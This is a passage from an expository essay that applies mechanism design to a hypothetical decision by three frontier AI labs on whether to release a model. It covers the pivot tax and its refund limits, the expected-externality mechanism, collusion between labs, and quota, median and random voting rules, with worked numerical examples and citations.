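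It returns nothing to the three labs. To find B's refund, the official looks only at the reports of A (+30) and C (−10). If B had reported +50, no lab would have been pivotal and the total tax would have been zero. B's refund is a third of that total, so it is also zero. A's refund is zero too, because a report of −50 from A would have left no lab pivotal. If release values can range widely enough, any lab could always have eliminated the tax by backing the others' preferred decision strongly enough.

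This rules out every scheme that gives refunds without adding new charges. When nobody is pivotal, no tax is collected, so every refund must be zero. A lab's refund depends only on the others' reports, so it must stay zero if the lab changes its own report.

For the textbook project whose cost the participants share equally, Apt, Conitzer and colleagues proved in *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008) that no Groves rule without a deficit can leave the group at least as well off as the pivot tax in every case and better off in some. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) reports that the Bailey–Cavallo method gives the same result as the pivot tax for such projects.

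A designer can still reduce the worst loss by charging more in other cases. Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for payment formulas that maximise the share of the highest possible total that the group is sure to keep. He used neural networks to search for formulas and an exact optimisation method to find the worst case for each. The best guarantee is two thirds for three or four people and five sevenths for five.

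Guo's rule for three people shows the trade-off. Suppose a bridge costs 30 and each person pays 10 towards it. If one person values the bridge at 30 and the others at nothing, the pivot tax collects 20 and Guo's rule collects 10. If all three value it at 30, nobody is pivotal, so the pivot tax collects nothing, but Guo's rule collects 30. These charges come on top of the cost of the bridge.

These guarantees do not carry over directly to the labs. They assume that nobody can lose more than their share of the project's cost, and the total includes the money people keep if there is no bridge. For the labs, hold is worth zero, so the tax can be larger than everything they gain from release. The quoted figures also depend on how carefully someone looks for the worst case. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier paper by Wang, Zuo and Guo, used random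 samples in place of the worst case. For one of Guo's ten-person rules, 10,000 random cases gave an apparent guarantee of 76.5%, but the exact figure was 68.5%.

Guo proved in 2026 that the guaranteed share can approach 100% as the group grows. The payment formula estimates each person's missing report from the others' reports, then the error in that estimate, then the error in the error estimate, and so on. The guarantee is informative only for groups in the thousands. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) showed that the surplus collected by the ordinary pivot tax also tends towards zero as the number of participants rises, so a large group loses little. A handful of frontier labs would get neither benefit, and when lost money is counted, a simple vote can sometimes beat the tax.

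Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, changed the mechanism so that participants report one after another. Someone who reports late may have several equally good reports available, and can pick one that reduces the others' taxes. If A and C have already reported, B knows that release will go ahead unless it pays 20 billion to stop it. B could report 0 instead of −12 at no cost to itself, and A's tax would fall from 22 to 10 billion. If everyone follows a suitable strategy of this kind, the group achieves the highest possible welfare. But B competes with A, and could just as easily report −19, also at no cost to itself, which would raise A's tax to 29 billion.

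### The expected-externality mechanism

The budget can balance if honesty no longer has to be a dominant strategy. The best-known way to do this is the expected-externality mechanism, which *Efficient incentives with social preferences* (Daske and March, 2024) traces to 1979 work by Kenneth Arrow and by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. Each lab pays or receives the average effect of its report on the others, given what everyone believes about their values. The others' actual reports do not change this amount, so sharing the money among them gives them no reason to misreport.

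Suppose everyone believes A's release value is equally likely to be 30 billion or 14 billion, and B's is equally likely to be −12 billion or −24 billion. Everyone knows that C's is −10 billion. Release is efficient only if A's value is 30 billion and B's is −12 billion.

If A reports 30, there is an even chance that B reports −12, in which case release costs B and C a combined 22 billion. The average cost is 11 billion, so A pays that amount. If B reports −12, there is an even chance that A reports 30, in which case release gives A and C a net gain of 20 billion. The average gain is 10 billion, so B receives that amount. The other two possible reports always lead to hold and involve no payment. To balance the budget, the designer can give A's 11 billion to C and have A pay B's 10 billion.

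| Values of A and B | Decision | Transfers to A, B and C | Payoffs of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30, −12 | release | −21, +10, +11 | +9, −2, +1 |
| +30, −24 | hold | −11, 0, +11 | −11, 0, +11 |
| +14, −12 | hold | −10, +10, 0 | −10, +10, 0 |
| +14, −24 | hold | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The transfers in every row add up to zero, and each lab does best on average by reporting its true value if the others do too. For example, if A's value is 14 billion and it reports 30 billion, it pays 11 billion for a 50% chance of a release, which is worth only 7 billion to it on average.

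This incentive depends on A's beliefs about B. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will report −12. A false report of 30 then brings an expected gain of 12.6 billion and still costs 11 billion, so A lies. If B does report −12, the labs release a model that makes them 8 billion worse off as a group.

The economist Robert Wilson objected in 1987 to theories that treat one player's probability estimates about another as common knowledge. Daske (2018), in *Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design*, notes that the expected-externality approach conflicts with this principle. Hellwig calls it highly implausible that a designer would know what participants believe about each other. He also proved that, with more than two participants, a rule that treats them all alike cannot both produce efficient decisions and balance the budget if its incentives must still work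 when those beliefs change. The objection is serious for frontier labs, which have too little shared experience of joint release decisions to form common estimates easily.

### Giving the money to the public

The loss of 14 billion in the running example counts only the labs. If A's 22 billion tax goes to the public, the public gains what the labs lose in tax, so the total is still +8 billion before counting any harm from the model. Guo treats payments that leave the group as wasted, which makes sense for neighbours who want their money back. But a release decision affects many people outside the group, who could use the money for safety research or to lower other taxes.

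The tax keeps reports honest only if no lab can change how much it benefits from the revenue by changing its own report. Suppose the money pays for safety research, and each dollar spent saves B 25 cents on its own research. If B is honest, A pays 22 billion and B saves 5.5 billion. If B reports −19, A pays 29 billion and B saves 7.25 billion, so B again has a reason to exaggerate.

If A gets the same saving, its 22 billion tax effectively falls to 16.5 billion. If release were really worth 18 billion to A, it would report more than 22 billion and force a release that makes the group 4 billion worse off.

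Spending the tax money directly on safety research is risky because labs use published safety methods and may win research grants. A government could instead fix its safety budget in advance and put the tax into general public funds, so that no lab's report changes how much research takes place.

The body that receives the money should also have no control over the hurdle for public harm, because it could increase its revenue by overstating the harm. In the running example, raising the hurdle from 0 to 7 billion would increase A's tax from 22 to 29 billion without changing the decision.

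### Who would join

Public benefits do not make the tax more attractive to the lab that pays it. A can instead release the model by itself.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A releases alone | +30 | −12 | −10 |
| Hold, with no mechanism | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pivot tax | +8 | −12 | −10 |

A keeps 8 billion under the mechanism and 30 billion if it acts alone, so it will join only if something binds it, such as a law against releasing outside the mechanism. The same is true of any lab with a profitable model, because the most it can get under the pivot tax is an untaxed release, which it could have had anyway. B and C gain nothing from A's membership in this example, but in the second, where the labs hold, B ends up with −15 billion instead of −20 billion, and C with −10 billion instead of −15 billion.

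If the law already banned the release, B and C would be the ones to object. They would rather stay out and have the model held for free, while A would gain 8 billion by joining.

The labs could instead try to reach a voluntary deal. In the second example, A's release would give it 30 billion and cost the others 35 billion. B could pay A 18 billion and C could pay it 14 billion to hold the model. Compared with a release, A and B would each be 2 billion better off and C would be 1 billion better off. But A has a reason to claim that the release is worth more than 30 billion, and B has a reason to understate its loss and let C pay.

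Better bargaining would not fully remove these difficulties. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller with private values cannot generally guarantee efficient trade if both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them. According to Hellwig, later results for public goods by Güth and Hellwig (1986), Rob (1988) and Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) are variations on this theorem. People with a lot to gain will admit it only if they can keep part of the gain, so the group cannot count on the full amount to cover its costs, and an outsider has to make up the difference.

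These theorems assume that participants already know their own values when they decide whether to join. Agreement is easier before they learn them. At that stage in the expected-externality example, A expects to lose 3 billion, while B expects to gain 2 billion and C 3 billion. If B pays A a fixed 1.5 billion and C pays A 2 billion, all three expect to gain compared with holding the model. Once they learn their values, A expects to lose 1.5 billion if its value is 14, as does B if its value is −24, and either would then want to leave. Labs might therefore sign an agreement before they know who will have the leading model, but it would have to bind them afterwards.

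Daske and March found an exception for groups of at least three members who care about each other's payoffs, out of altruism or spite, and keep private how strongly they feel. Extra transfers based on the feelings they report can make everyone willing to join while keeping decisions efficient and the budget balanced. The transfers may have to be extremely large, and the method still needs shared beliefs, so it offers little to rival companies.

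Athanasiou and Valletta (2023), in *Binary public decisions with a status quo*, kept the stricter standard of dominant strategies. They also required that nobody end up worse off than under the status quo and that no outside money be used. They proved that nobody can then pay or receive anything under hold. Once they excluded every rule that another could improve on for some participants without hurting any, the remaining rules used fixed lists of prices that add up to zero. Under these rules, the group releases the model only if every member accepts their price.

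Such a list might have A pay 24 billion, of which B gets 13 billion and C gets 11 billion. In the running example all three would accept and gain 6, 1 and 1 billion respectively, and no money would be lost. But someone has to choose the prices without knowing the values. If B stood to lose 15 billion instead of 12, it would refuse, and the labs would hold a model whose release would be worth 5 billion to them in total. If the rule must also treat every lab alike, all the prices have to be zero, which leaves only a unanimous vote without payments. That vote would block the release in the running example because B and C would vote against it.

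## How two labs can defeat the tax together

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy holds the other labs' reports fixed while one lab changes its own, so it does not cover two labs that change their reports together.

In the running example, where the release values of A, B and C are +30, −12 and −10 billion dollars, B ends up worse off if it alone reports −40. If C also reports −40, the total is 30 − 40 − 40 = −50, so the decision is hold. Without either one of these two reports, the total would be −10 and the decision would still be hold, so neither B nor C is pivotal and neither pays.

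| Reports of A, B and C | Decision | Tax | Payoffs of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30, −12, −10 | release | A pays 22 | +8, −12, −10 |
| +30, −40, −10 | hold | B pays 20 | 0, −20, 0 |
| +30, −12, −40 | hold | C pays 18 | 0, 0, −18 |
| +30, −40, −40 | hold | none | 0, 0, 0 |

B's tax depends on the total of A's and C's reports, so B can't change its own price, but its ally C can. C's false report changes that total from +20 to −10, which removes B's tax, and B's false report removes C's tax in the same way.

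Compared with honest reporting, B gains 12 billion and C gains 10 billion. A loses 8 billion, and the public loses the 22 billion that A would have paid in tax.

### Why the pact holds without trust

Suppose B and C agree to report −40 each, then fill in their reports in private. If C breaks the agreement and reports its true value of −10, the decision is still hold and C still pays nothing, so C gains nothing, but B now owes 20 billion. If B instead reports truthfully, it also gains nothing, and C owes 18 billion.

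The false reports are therefore a Nash equilibrium, so the two labs don't need a contract to enforce them. They don't need a side payment either, because both avoid a loss at no cost. The agreement could still fail, because C has no selfish reason to keep its promise and might want a competitor to be charged 20 billion. But B could also break its promise to C, and could retaliate at the next release decision.

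A cannot profitably break the pact by raising its report. It would need to report more than 80 billion, and would then pay 80 billion for a release worth 30 billion to it.

B and C risk paying too much if they misjudge A. If A's release value were 60 billion, their reports of −40 would still stop the release, but each would pay 20 billion, which is more than it would have lost from the release. Green and Laffont (1979) illustrate this risk in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* with a project that harms one person by 3 and is worth 1 to each of two others. If the two supporters both report 3, the project goes ahead and nobody pays. If the opponent instead reports a loss of 5, the project still goes ahead, but each supporter owes 2 for something worth 1.

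Colluders can avoid the risk by exaggerating further if they know the most that the other side could report. If A's release value could not exceed 100 billion, B and C could each report −100 billion and be sure of paying nothing. Green and Laffont calculate that colluders in a large population who cannot predict the other reports should each report about n times their group's average value, where n is the number of colluders. B and C would each report −22 billion under that formula. This would still stop the release, and each would pay 8 billion, less than it would have lost from the release.

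### Colluding for a release, or only to avoid the tax

Labs that favour a release can use the same method. With the signs in the example reversed, a new model would cost A 30 billion and bring B 12 billion and C 10 billion. The honest total is −8, so the labs should hold. If B and C each report +40, the total is +50, and it would still be +10 if either report were removed. The labs release the model, nobody pays a tax, and A loses 30 billion.

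*Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) points out that a group can also collude to lower its payments without changing the decision. In the earlier example with values of +30, −20 and −15, the labs correctly hold the model, and B and C pay 15 and 10 billion. If B and C both report −30 instead, the labs still hold the model, but neither pays anything.

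With side payments, all three labs can share such a saving. In the original example, A could give B and C 1 billion each to report zero. The release would then go ahead untaxed, and the public would lose the full 22 billion in tax. A would end up with 28 billion instead of 8, B with −11 instead of −12, and C with −9 instead of −10.

### Why no payment formula can prevent it

Green and Laffont treat a coalition as a single participant whose payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs. They prove that no mechanism can always produce the efficient decision and also make honesty a dominant strategy for every individual and every coalition. Bennett and Conn proved the same result independently. Green and Laffont also show that the impossibility remains even if the mechanism only has to guard against coalitions of one size, such as pairs.

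In the proof for a pair, suppose A reports +30, and B and C can each have a value of −10 or −20, within a continuous range of possible values. To make each lab report honestly when acting alone, the designer must use Groves payments. With A's report fixed, the term h_B in B's payment depends only on C's report, and the term h_C in C's payment depends only on B's.

For B and C to report honestly as a pair, the designer must also give them a joint Groves payment. Their combined transfer must be K under hold and K + 30 under release, where K does not depend on what they report.

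| Report of B | Report of C | Decision | What honesty by the pair requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | release | 40 + h_B(−10) + h_C(−10) = K + 30 |
| −20 | −20 | hold | h_B(−20) + h_C(−20) = K |
| −10 | −20 | hold | h_B(−20) + h_C(−10) = K |
| −20 | −10 | hold | h_B(−10) + h_C(−20) = K |

The 40 in the first row comes from the 20 billion that each lab receives for the value the other two report. Adding the first two rows gives 2K − 10 for the sum of the four h terms, but adding the last two gives 2K, so no formula can satisfy both.

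The official can avoid this contradiction by finding out in advance which labs will act together and requiring a joint report from them. B and C would then report −22, the release would go ahead, and A would pay 22 billion. If the pair inflated its joint report to −40, it would pay 30 billion to avoid a loss of 22 billion, so the pact is profitable only while the official does not know about it.

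### Small groups are the most exposed

Green and Laffont are more reassuring about large populations, where two people are unlikely to affect the outcome and so have little to gain from colluding. They show that the chance of finding a coalition that brings each member more than a trivial expected gain becomes very small as the population grows, provided the coalition is smaller than the sixth root of the population. For a million people, this covers coalitions of fewer than ten. For six labs, the sixth root is about 1.35, so the finding doesn't cover even a coalition of two.

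They expect larger coalitions to fail because members would be tempted to cheat on each other, their gross exaggerations would reveal the collusion, and the authorities could easily infiltrate them. An agreement between two chief executives is much harder to infiltrate. Green and Laffont note that colluding without communication is difficult because the best lie depends on how many others are lying, but B and C may already know that they are the only two objectors.

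With three to six labs, one private conversation between two of them may be enough to defeat the tax. Six labs form 15 pairs, and any two labs that want the same decision could collude if there is no limit on the values they can report.

### One owner with two reporting labs

An owner that controls two reporting labs can do this without talking to anyone. Suppose B's owner splits it into two companies that would each lose 6 billion from the release, and has both report −20. With A at +30 and C at −10, the total is −20, so the labs hold the model. If either of B's companies is left out, the total is zero and the labs still hold, so neither company pays. As a single company, B would have paid 20 billion for the same result.

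A's owner can do the same to obtain a release. If it reports +23 through each of two companies, the total is 46 − 22 = +24, and removing either one would still leave +1. The release goes ahead and A's owner saves the whole 22 billion tax. The same two reports would also secure the release if it were worth only 18 billion to A, but the three labs together would then be 4 billion worse off.

Splitting a company reduces the tax even when both halves report honestly. If each half of A reports +15, each is pivotal and pays 7 billion, so A's owner pays 14 billion instead of 22 billion. The official must therefore require companies under common control to submit a single report, and must know who controls each company.

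### Shareholdings and cloud contracts

The dominance proof assumes that each lab cares only about its own payoff, but a lab that owns shares in a rival also cares about the rival's tax.

Suppose B owns 25% of A. If everyone reports honestly, A keeps 8 billion after tax and B's share of that is 2 billion, so B's payoff is −10 billion. If B reports +10 instead of −12, its report cancels C's and A pays no tax. A then keeps 30 billion, B's share rises to 7.5 billion, and B's payoff improves to −4.5 billion. B gains 5.5 billion by lying, without needing an agreement with anyone.

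The lie can also change the decision. If A's release value were 18 billion, honest reports would lead the labs to hold the model, and B would pay 8 billion in tax. By reporting +10, B would let the release go ahead, lose 12 billion in its own business and gain 4.5 billion through its shares, for a net loss of 7.5 billion instead of 8 billion. The labs would then release a model that makes them 4 billion worse off as a group.

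A joint report doesn't solve this problem. B bears all of its 12 billion loss but receives only a quarter of A's gain, so the managers of A and B would disagree about what to report.

An investor with shares in both B and C gains if the labs collude, and could use seats on the two boards to arrange it.

Cloud partnerships, in which one company rents computing power to another, are less of a problem if the price is fixed. Suppose B rents computing power to A at a fixed hourly rate and expects to rent out more after a release. The extra income is part of B's own release value, and A's tax does not affect it. But if the contract gives B a share of A's profits, B gains whenever A's tax falls, just as a shareholder would. As a supplier, B may also be able to estimate A's release value from A's orders, which would make it easier for B to choose a safe exaggeration.

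Companies that build their own models have also invested in other AI developers and sold them cloud services. An official would need to see these contracts and shareholdings before treating each lab's report as independent.

### Designs that exploit the colluders' ignorance

Green and Laffont assumed that a coalition can coordinate perfectly. In practice, colluders may not know each other's values and may lie to each other. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) models two people who benefit from a public good and collude through a go-between. The go-between proposes false reports and side payments, but each person can refuse, and each must have a reason to tell the go-between the truth. A designer can choose payments that make it too difficult for them to agree on a profitable lie.

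If the two people's values are unrelated, the designer can prevent collusion without any loss. If the values are positively correlated, the designer must usually accept an inefficient amount of the public good. B's and C's losses are probably correlated, because both depend on how good A's model is.

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, found a more general method, which they illustrate with a buyer and two suppliers whose costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In an ordinary auction, the lower bidder gets the job at the higher bidder's price, and the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, one of them bids 1 and the buyer pays 1. Che and Kim instead have the buyer pay a fixed 2/3 to the losing bidder, who must then pay the winner whatever the winner bid. The buyer now pays the same amount whatever the suppliers do, and any money one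 supplier gains by rigging the bids comes from the other, so they have nothing to gain as a pair.

The method also works when only some participants collude, as long as the designer can identify two members of any possible coalition and the participants' values are unrelated. Che and Kim left open the case of partial collusion with correlated values, which probably describes B and C.

The method is also hard to use for a release decision because it assumes that the labs do not collude over whether to join, can bear large and unpredictable payments, and share the same beliefs about each other's values. The method shares a weakness with the expected-externality mechanism, since honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Che and Kim's guarantee protects the organiser's expected payoff. A lab outside the pact would still have reason to join and report honestly, but it could lose part of what it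 would have gained without collusion.

The colluders' ignorance does not protect the pivot tax in the same way. B and C can safely report −40 without knowing each other's exact losses, as long as both oppose the release and A's value is below 40 billion.

### Caps, audits and bans on contact

An equal cap on every report does not stop the pact. If no lab can report more than 25 billion in either direction, A reports +25 and B and C each report −25. Either objector's report alone cancels A's, so neither objector is pivotal.

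The official could instead cap each lab's report near its likely stakes. If B and C could report no loss above 19 billion, they could still stop the release together, but each would pay 11 billion. Their combined bill of 22 billion equals what they would have lost from the release, so as a pair they would gain nothing by stopping it. But if B's true loss were 25 billion, the correct total would be −5 billion, while the capped reports would add up to +1 billion and the labs would release the model. To set good caps, the official must already know roughly how much each lab stands to gain or lose, which is the information the reports are meant to provide.

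Some auction designs depend on similar knowledge. *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies* (Deckelbaum and Micali, 2016) describes an earlier mechanism by Chen and Micali for selling several units of a good. The mechanism resists collusion only if the designer knows the highest value any bidder could place on a unit and can impose high fines.

Audits would not have to be very precise, because to stop the release without paying, B and C must each report a loss of at least 30 billion, 2.5 times B's true loss and three times C's. But an auditor would have trouble proving the lie, because a successful pact prevents the release and so the losses never occur. The main evidence would be the labs' own forecasts. Heavy fines for overstatement might also lead an honest but pessimistic lab to understate its loss.

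A ban on contact may be more effective. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (Feri, Gantner and colleagues, 2012) tested the pivot tax in a laboratory and found little collusion unless participants could talk to each other. Competition law may already forbid B and C from agreeing on their reports, but there would be no side payments for an investigator to trace. B could also announce publicly that the release would be ruinous, and C could infer what to report. A complete ban would stop labs from sharing safety data before they decide, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest such sharing as one remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

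### What remains if groups must not gain by lying

Bierbrauer and Hellwig ask which rules remain possible if no group may be able to profit by lying together. They require the rule to treat participants alike and to work whatever participants believe about each other. They also give colluders less power than Green and Laffont do, by excluding side payments and any pact that some of its members would want to break together.

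Only voting rules meet these conditions. Each participant's payment can depend on the decision but not on the reported values, because a group could otherwise lie to reduce its bill. The decision can depend only on how many participants favour each option, because participants on the same side could otherwise exaggerate together.

Their example is a project that costs ten people 4 each. Seven of them value it at 3 and three value it at 10, for a total of 51 against a cost of 40. Under the pivot tax the project goes ahead and everyone pays 4, so each of the seven loses 1. If all seven report zero, the reported total falls to 30, the project fails and nobody pays. Under a vote the seven would have no reason to lie, but the designer would learn only that they opposed the project, not that each would lose just 1.

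## Deciding by vote when no payments are allowed

If the labs can only release or hold, several ordinary voting rules are strategy-proof and make no lab a dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which people often summarise as proof that voters can manipulate every voting rule except a dictatorship, does not apply to a choice between two options.

### Quota rules for release and hold

Under a quota rule, each lab votes yes or no, and the labs release the model if at least k of them vote yes. An extra yes vote can turn a hold into a release but never the reverse, so no lab can gain by voting against its own preference, whatever the others do. With three labs, k = 2 is a majority vote and k = 3 is a unanimity rule. Unanimity gives every lab a veto over release, but no lab is a dictator, because none can force a release on its own.

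Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that, with two options and no indifferent voters, quota rules are the only strategy-proof rules that treat all voters alike. Basile, Rao and Rao (2020), in *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice*, extended the result to voters who may be indifferent. When voters may be indifferent, the official goes down a list of quotas until one decides the outcome. For example, three labs might agree that two votes for either option are decisive. If neither option gets two votes, one vote to hold is enough to hold, and if nobody votes to hold, one vote to release is enough to release. If all three labs are indifferent, they hold.

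A quota rule is simple, but it does not account for how much each lab cares. In the running example, a majority votes to hold although the total value of release is +8 billion dollars. If the values were +1, +1 and −50 billion, a majority would vote to release although the total would be −48 billion.

| Values of A, B and C | Total | One yes needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
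| +30, −12, −10 | +8 | release | hold | hold |
| +1, +1, −50 | −48 | release | release | hold |

No quota gets both cases right, because two yes votes meet any quota that one meets. Giving A extra votes would not help much either. To win the first case, A would need more votes than B and C combined, and it could then release whenever it liked, as it can without any mechanism.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says

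Voting becomes harder to protect from manipulation when the labs have a third option, such as a staged release in which only approved customers get access at first. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the theorem about such choices, in papers published in 1973 and 1975. It concerns rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and pick a single winner, under four conditions:

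- At least three options can actually win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- Chance plays no part in the result.
- The rule does not use payments.

Any such rule either gives some voter a reason to misreport in at least one situation or makes one voter a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

The theorem does not apply to the pivot tax, because the tax uses payments. With payments, an outcome consists of a decision and a bill for each lab. Every lab prefers a smaller bill to a larger one, so many rankings of the outcomes are impossible.

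Replacing the ballot with another procedure would not help. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the theorem from a more general result about games, that only trivial procedures guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences.

Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a short proof. If a rule is strategy-proof and every option can win, an option that everyone ranks first must win. A winning option must also keep winning when voters change their rankings, as long as no voter moves another option above it. Otherwise, some voter could gain by submitting their old ranking instead of their new one, or the reverse.

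Suppose all three labs rank hold first and release last, so hold wins. Then release moves to the top of each lab's ranking, one lab at a time. Release must win once all three rank it first, so the winner changes from hold to release when one particular lab's ranking changes, say lab B's.

Reny then rearranges the rankings in steps that leave only hold and release as possible winners. In the last step, A and C rank staged release first, release second and hold last, while B ranks hold first, staged release second and release last. Release cannot win here, because all three labs prefer staged release to it. If release did win, it would still have to win after every lab moved staged release to the top of its ranking. But staged release must win when every lab ranks it first.

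So hold wins, even though A and C both rank it last. They cannot rank it any lower, so B gets hold whenever B ranks it first. The same argument produces a dictator for each of the other options. The dictator must be the same lab for every option, because two labs with different favourites could not both get their first choice.

The proof rules out release by comparing it with a third option that everyone prefers, so the proof fails when there are only two options.

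### Voting for a second choice

As an example of manipulation, suppose the labs rank the three options as follows. Unlike in the running example, B prefers a full release to no release.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | release | staged release | hold |
| Second choice | staged release | release | staged release |
| Last choice | hold | hold | release |

Each lab votes for one option. The option with the most votes wins, and the labs hold if there is a tie. If all three vote honestly, each option gets one vote and the labs hold, which is A's last choice. If A instead votes for staged release, its second choice, that option wins by two votes to one, so A does better by misreporting its first choice.

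B is also tempted to vote dishonestly. If A votes honestly, B can vote for release and get its second choice instead of its last. But if both switch, A votes for staged release and B votes for release, so the vote ties again and the labs hold, which both A and B were trying to prevent.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give a similar example with three voters and describe the drawbacks of this kind of voting. Voters waste effort predicting each other, and the well informed gain influence that the rest lose. The count also becomes a poor record of what people wanted. An official who saw two votes for staged release would not know that A had wanted a full release.

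Computer scientists have looked for voting rules under which a profitable lie is too hard to calculate. One candidate is the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular option and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice. Finding a successful lie under this rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. That difficulty would not protect the labs, because there are only six ways to rank three options and a lab could try them all.

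### The median rule

The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking, which is sometimes too pessimistic. Full release, staged release and hold form a line from most to least open. A lab has single-peaked preferences if it has a favourite on this line and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. All three rankings in the example are single-peaked.

Under the median rule, each lab names its favourite option, the official orders the answers from most to least open, and the middle answer wins. Here the answers are release, staged release and hold, so staged release wins. A would prefer a full release but cannot get it by lying. If it names staged release, nothing changes, and if it names hold, hold wins. C likewise cannot get hold by lying, and B already has its favourite. A lab whose favourite is not the median can change the result only by naming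 an option on the other side of the median, which moves the result further from what the lab wants, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which each voter names only a favourite. As Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013) summarise his result in *Optimal Voting Rules*, every such rule that is efficient and strategy-proof and treats voters alike takes the median of the voters' answers and a set of fixed "phantom" answers, with one fewer phantom than there are voters. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, covers any set of points on a line, including three separate options.

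A designer can use the phantoms to make the rule more cautious. With three labs there are two phantoms, and placing one at each end gives the ordinary median. If the designer puts one at hold and one at staged release, a full release needs all three labs to name it, and a staged release needs at least two labs to name a staged or full release. With only two options, the phantoms set the number of labs needed for release. Gershkov and colleagues calculate the positions that give the highest expected total value. These positions move the result from the median voter's choice towards the average voter's, so if objectors usually lose more than supporters gain, the phantoms should be nearer to hold.

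Some release options would not fit on such a line. Suppose C's main rivals are among the customers approved for staged release. C might then rank hold first, full release second and staged release last, because a full release would at least give everyone the same access. If all three labs vote honestly, the median is still staged release. If C instead votes for full release, the option furthest from its favourite, the votes are full release, staged release and full release. The labs then release the model in full, which C prefers to staged release.

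If every lab liked the middle option least, the rule could not use it. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024) cites a 2014 proof by Manjunath that a strategy-proof rule can then have at most two possible results.

Placing the options on a line also fails when they differ in several ways. Immediate release to approved customers comes sooner but reaches fewer people than release to everyone in six months, so labs may disagree about which is more open. The official cannot solve this by rejecting ballots that don't fit the line because, as Conitzer and Walsh point out, that would force some voters to misreport their preferences.

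### Drawing a ballot at random

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, examined voting rules that can use a lottery. The simplest example is a random dictatorship, in which each lab writes down its favourite option, the official draws one ballot at random, and the labs carry out the option on it. A lab's ballot matters only if the official draws it, and then the lab gets what it wrote, so it has no reason to lie. Another strategy-proof scheme draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

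Gibbard proved that when voters rank the options and are never indifferent, every strategy-proof rule of this sort is a lottery over rules that either depend on a single voter's ranking or allow only two options to win. If there are at least three options and the rule must also never pick one that everyone likes less than another, it has to be a lottery over dictators. Gibbard considered such rules grossly defective for making community decisions.

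A random dictatorship can produce a lottery even when all the voters would prefer the same option for certain. With the three rankings in the table, each option has a one in three chance. Suppose A values release at 30 billion dollars, staged release at 20 billion and hold at zero. The lottery is worth about 16.7 billion to A on average, less than the 20 billion from a certain staged release. Suppose C loses 10 billion from a full release, 3 billion from a staged one and nothing from a hold. C loses about 4.3 billion on average from the lottery, so it would also prefer a certain staged release, and so would B. Gibbard showed that a strategy-proof rule always avoids such lotteries only if it is an outright dictatorship.

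A lottery is especially hard to accept when one outcome is irreversible. In the running example, a random ballot gives a one in three chance of release. B and C cannot undo a release, but after a hold A can ask for another draw when it next has something new to offer. Over five independent draws, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%.

A random ballot also lacks a majority vote's protection against honest mistakes. In the earlier example of five labs, it would release an unsafe model 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% under a majority vote.

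### When a vote does better than the pivot tax

With only two options, the labs can use a quota rule instead of a lottery. They then have to weigh a vote, which sometimes picks the wrong option, against the pivot tax, which picks the right one but can take money out of the group.

*Why voting?* (Drexl and Kleiner, 2018) makes this comparison. In its model, a committee accepts or rejects a proposal, and each member privately knows its value to them, which can be positive or negative. The designer treats these values as independent draws from a single distribution, and may use payments but no outside money. The rule must be strategy-proof, and its decision must not depend on which member made which report. Members may abstain and pay nothing, but the decision still applies to them. The aim is to maximise the members' expected total payoff, so any money that leaves the group counts as a loss.

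Under these conditions the designer cannot refund any of the money, for the same reason that the three labs could not get the pivot tax back. Any rule that depends on strength of preference therefore loses money in some cases, and only quota rules always balance the budget.

The main result depends on how the members' values are distributed. Let F(v) be the probability that a member's value is at most v, and f(v) the probability density at v. Drexl and Kleiner assume increasing hazard rates, which means that f(v) / (1 − F(v)) never falls as v increases from zero, with a mirror-image condition for negative values. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions meet this condition. The condition fails if most stakes are small but a few are enormous.

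When the condition holds, the best rule is a quota rule without payments. The group's expected payoff after payments can be calculated by counting a supporter with value v as contributing (1 − F(v)) / f(v) to an accepted proposal. If members' values are spread evenly between −3 and +3, this contribution is 3 − v, so a supporter with a value of 1 contributes 2 and one with a value of 3 contributes nothing. The designer would therefore prefer to accept proposals more readily when supporters care less, but no strategy-proof rule can do this because strong supporters would understate their values. The best available rule is therefore one that ignores how strongly supporters feel, as a quota rule does.

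For two members with these values, Drexl and Kleiner calculate the expected total payoff under each rule. The same calculation is possible for three.

| Rule | Two members | Three members |
|---|---|---|
| Best decision if everyone's value were known | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Best vote | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Pivot tax, with the money lost | 0.50 | 0.66 |

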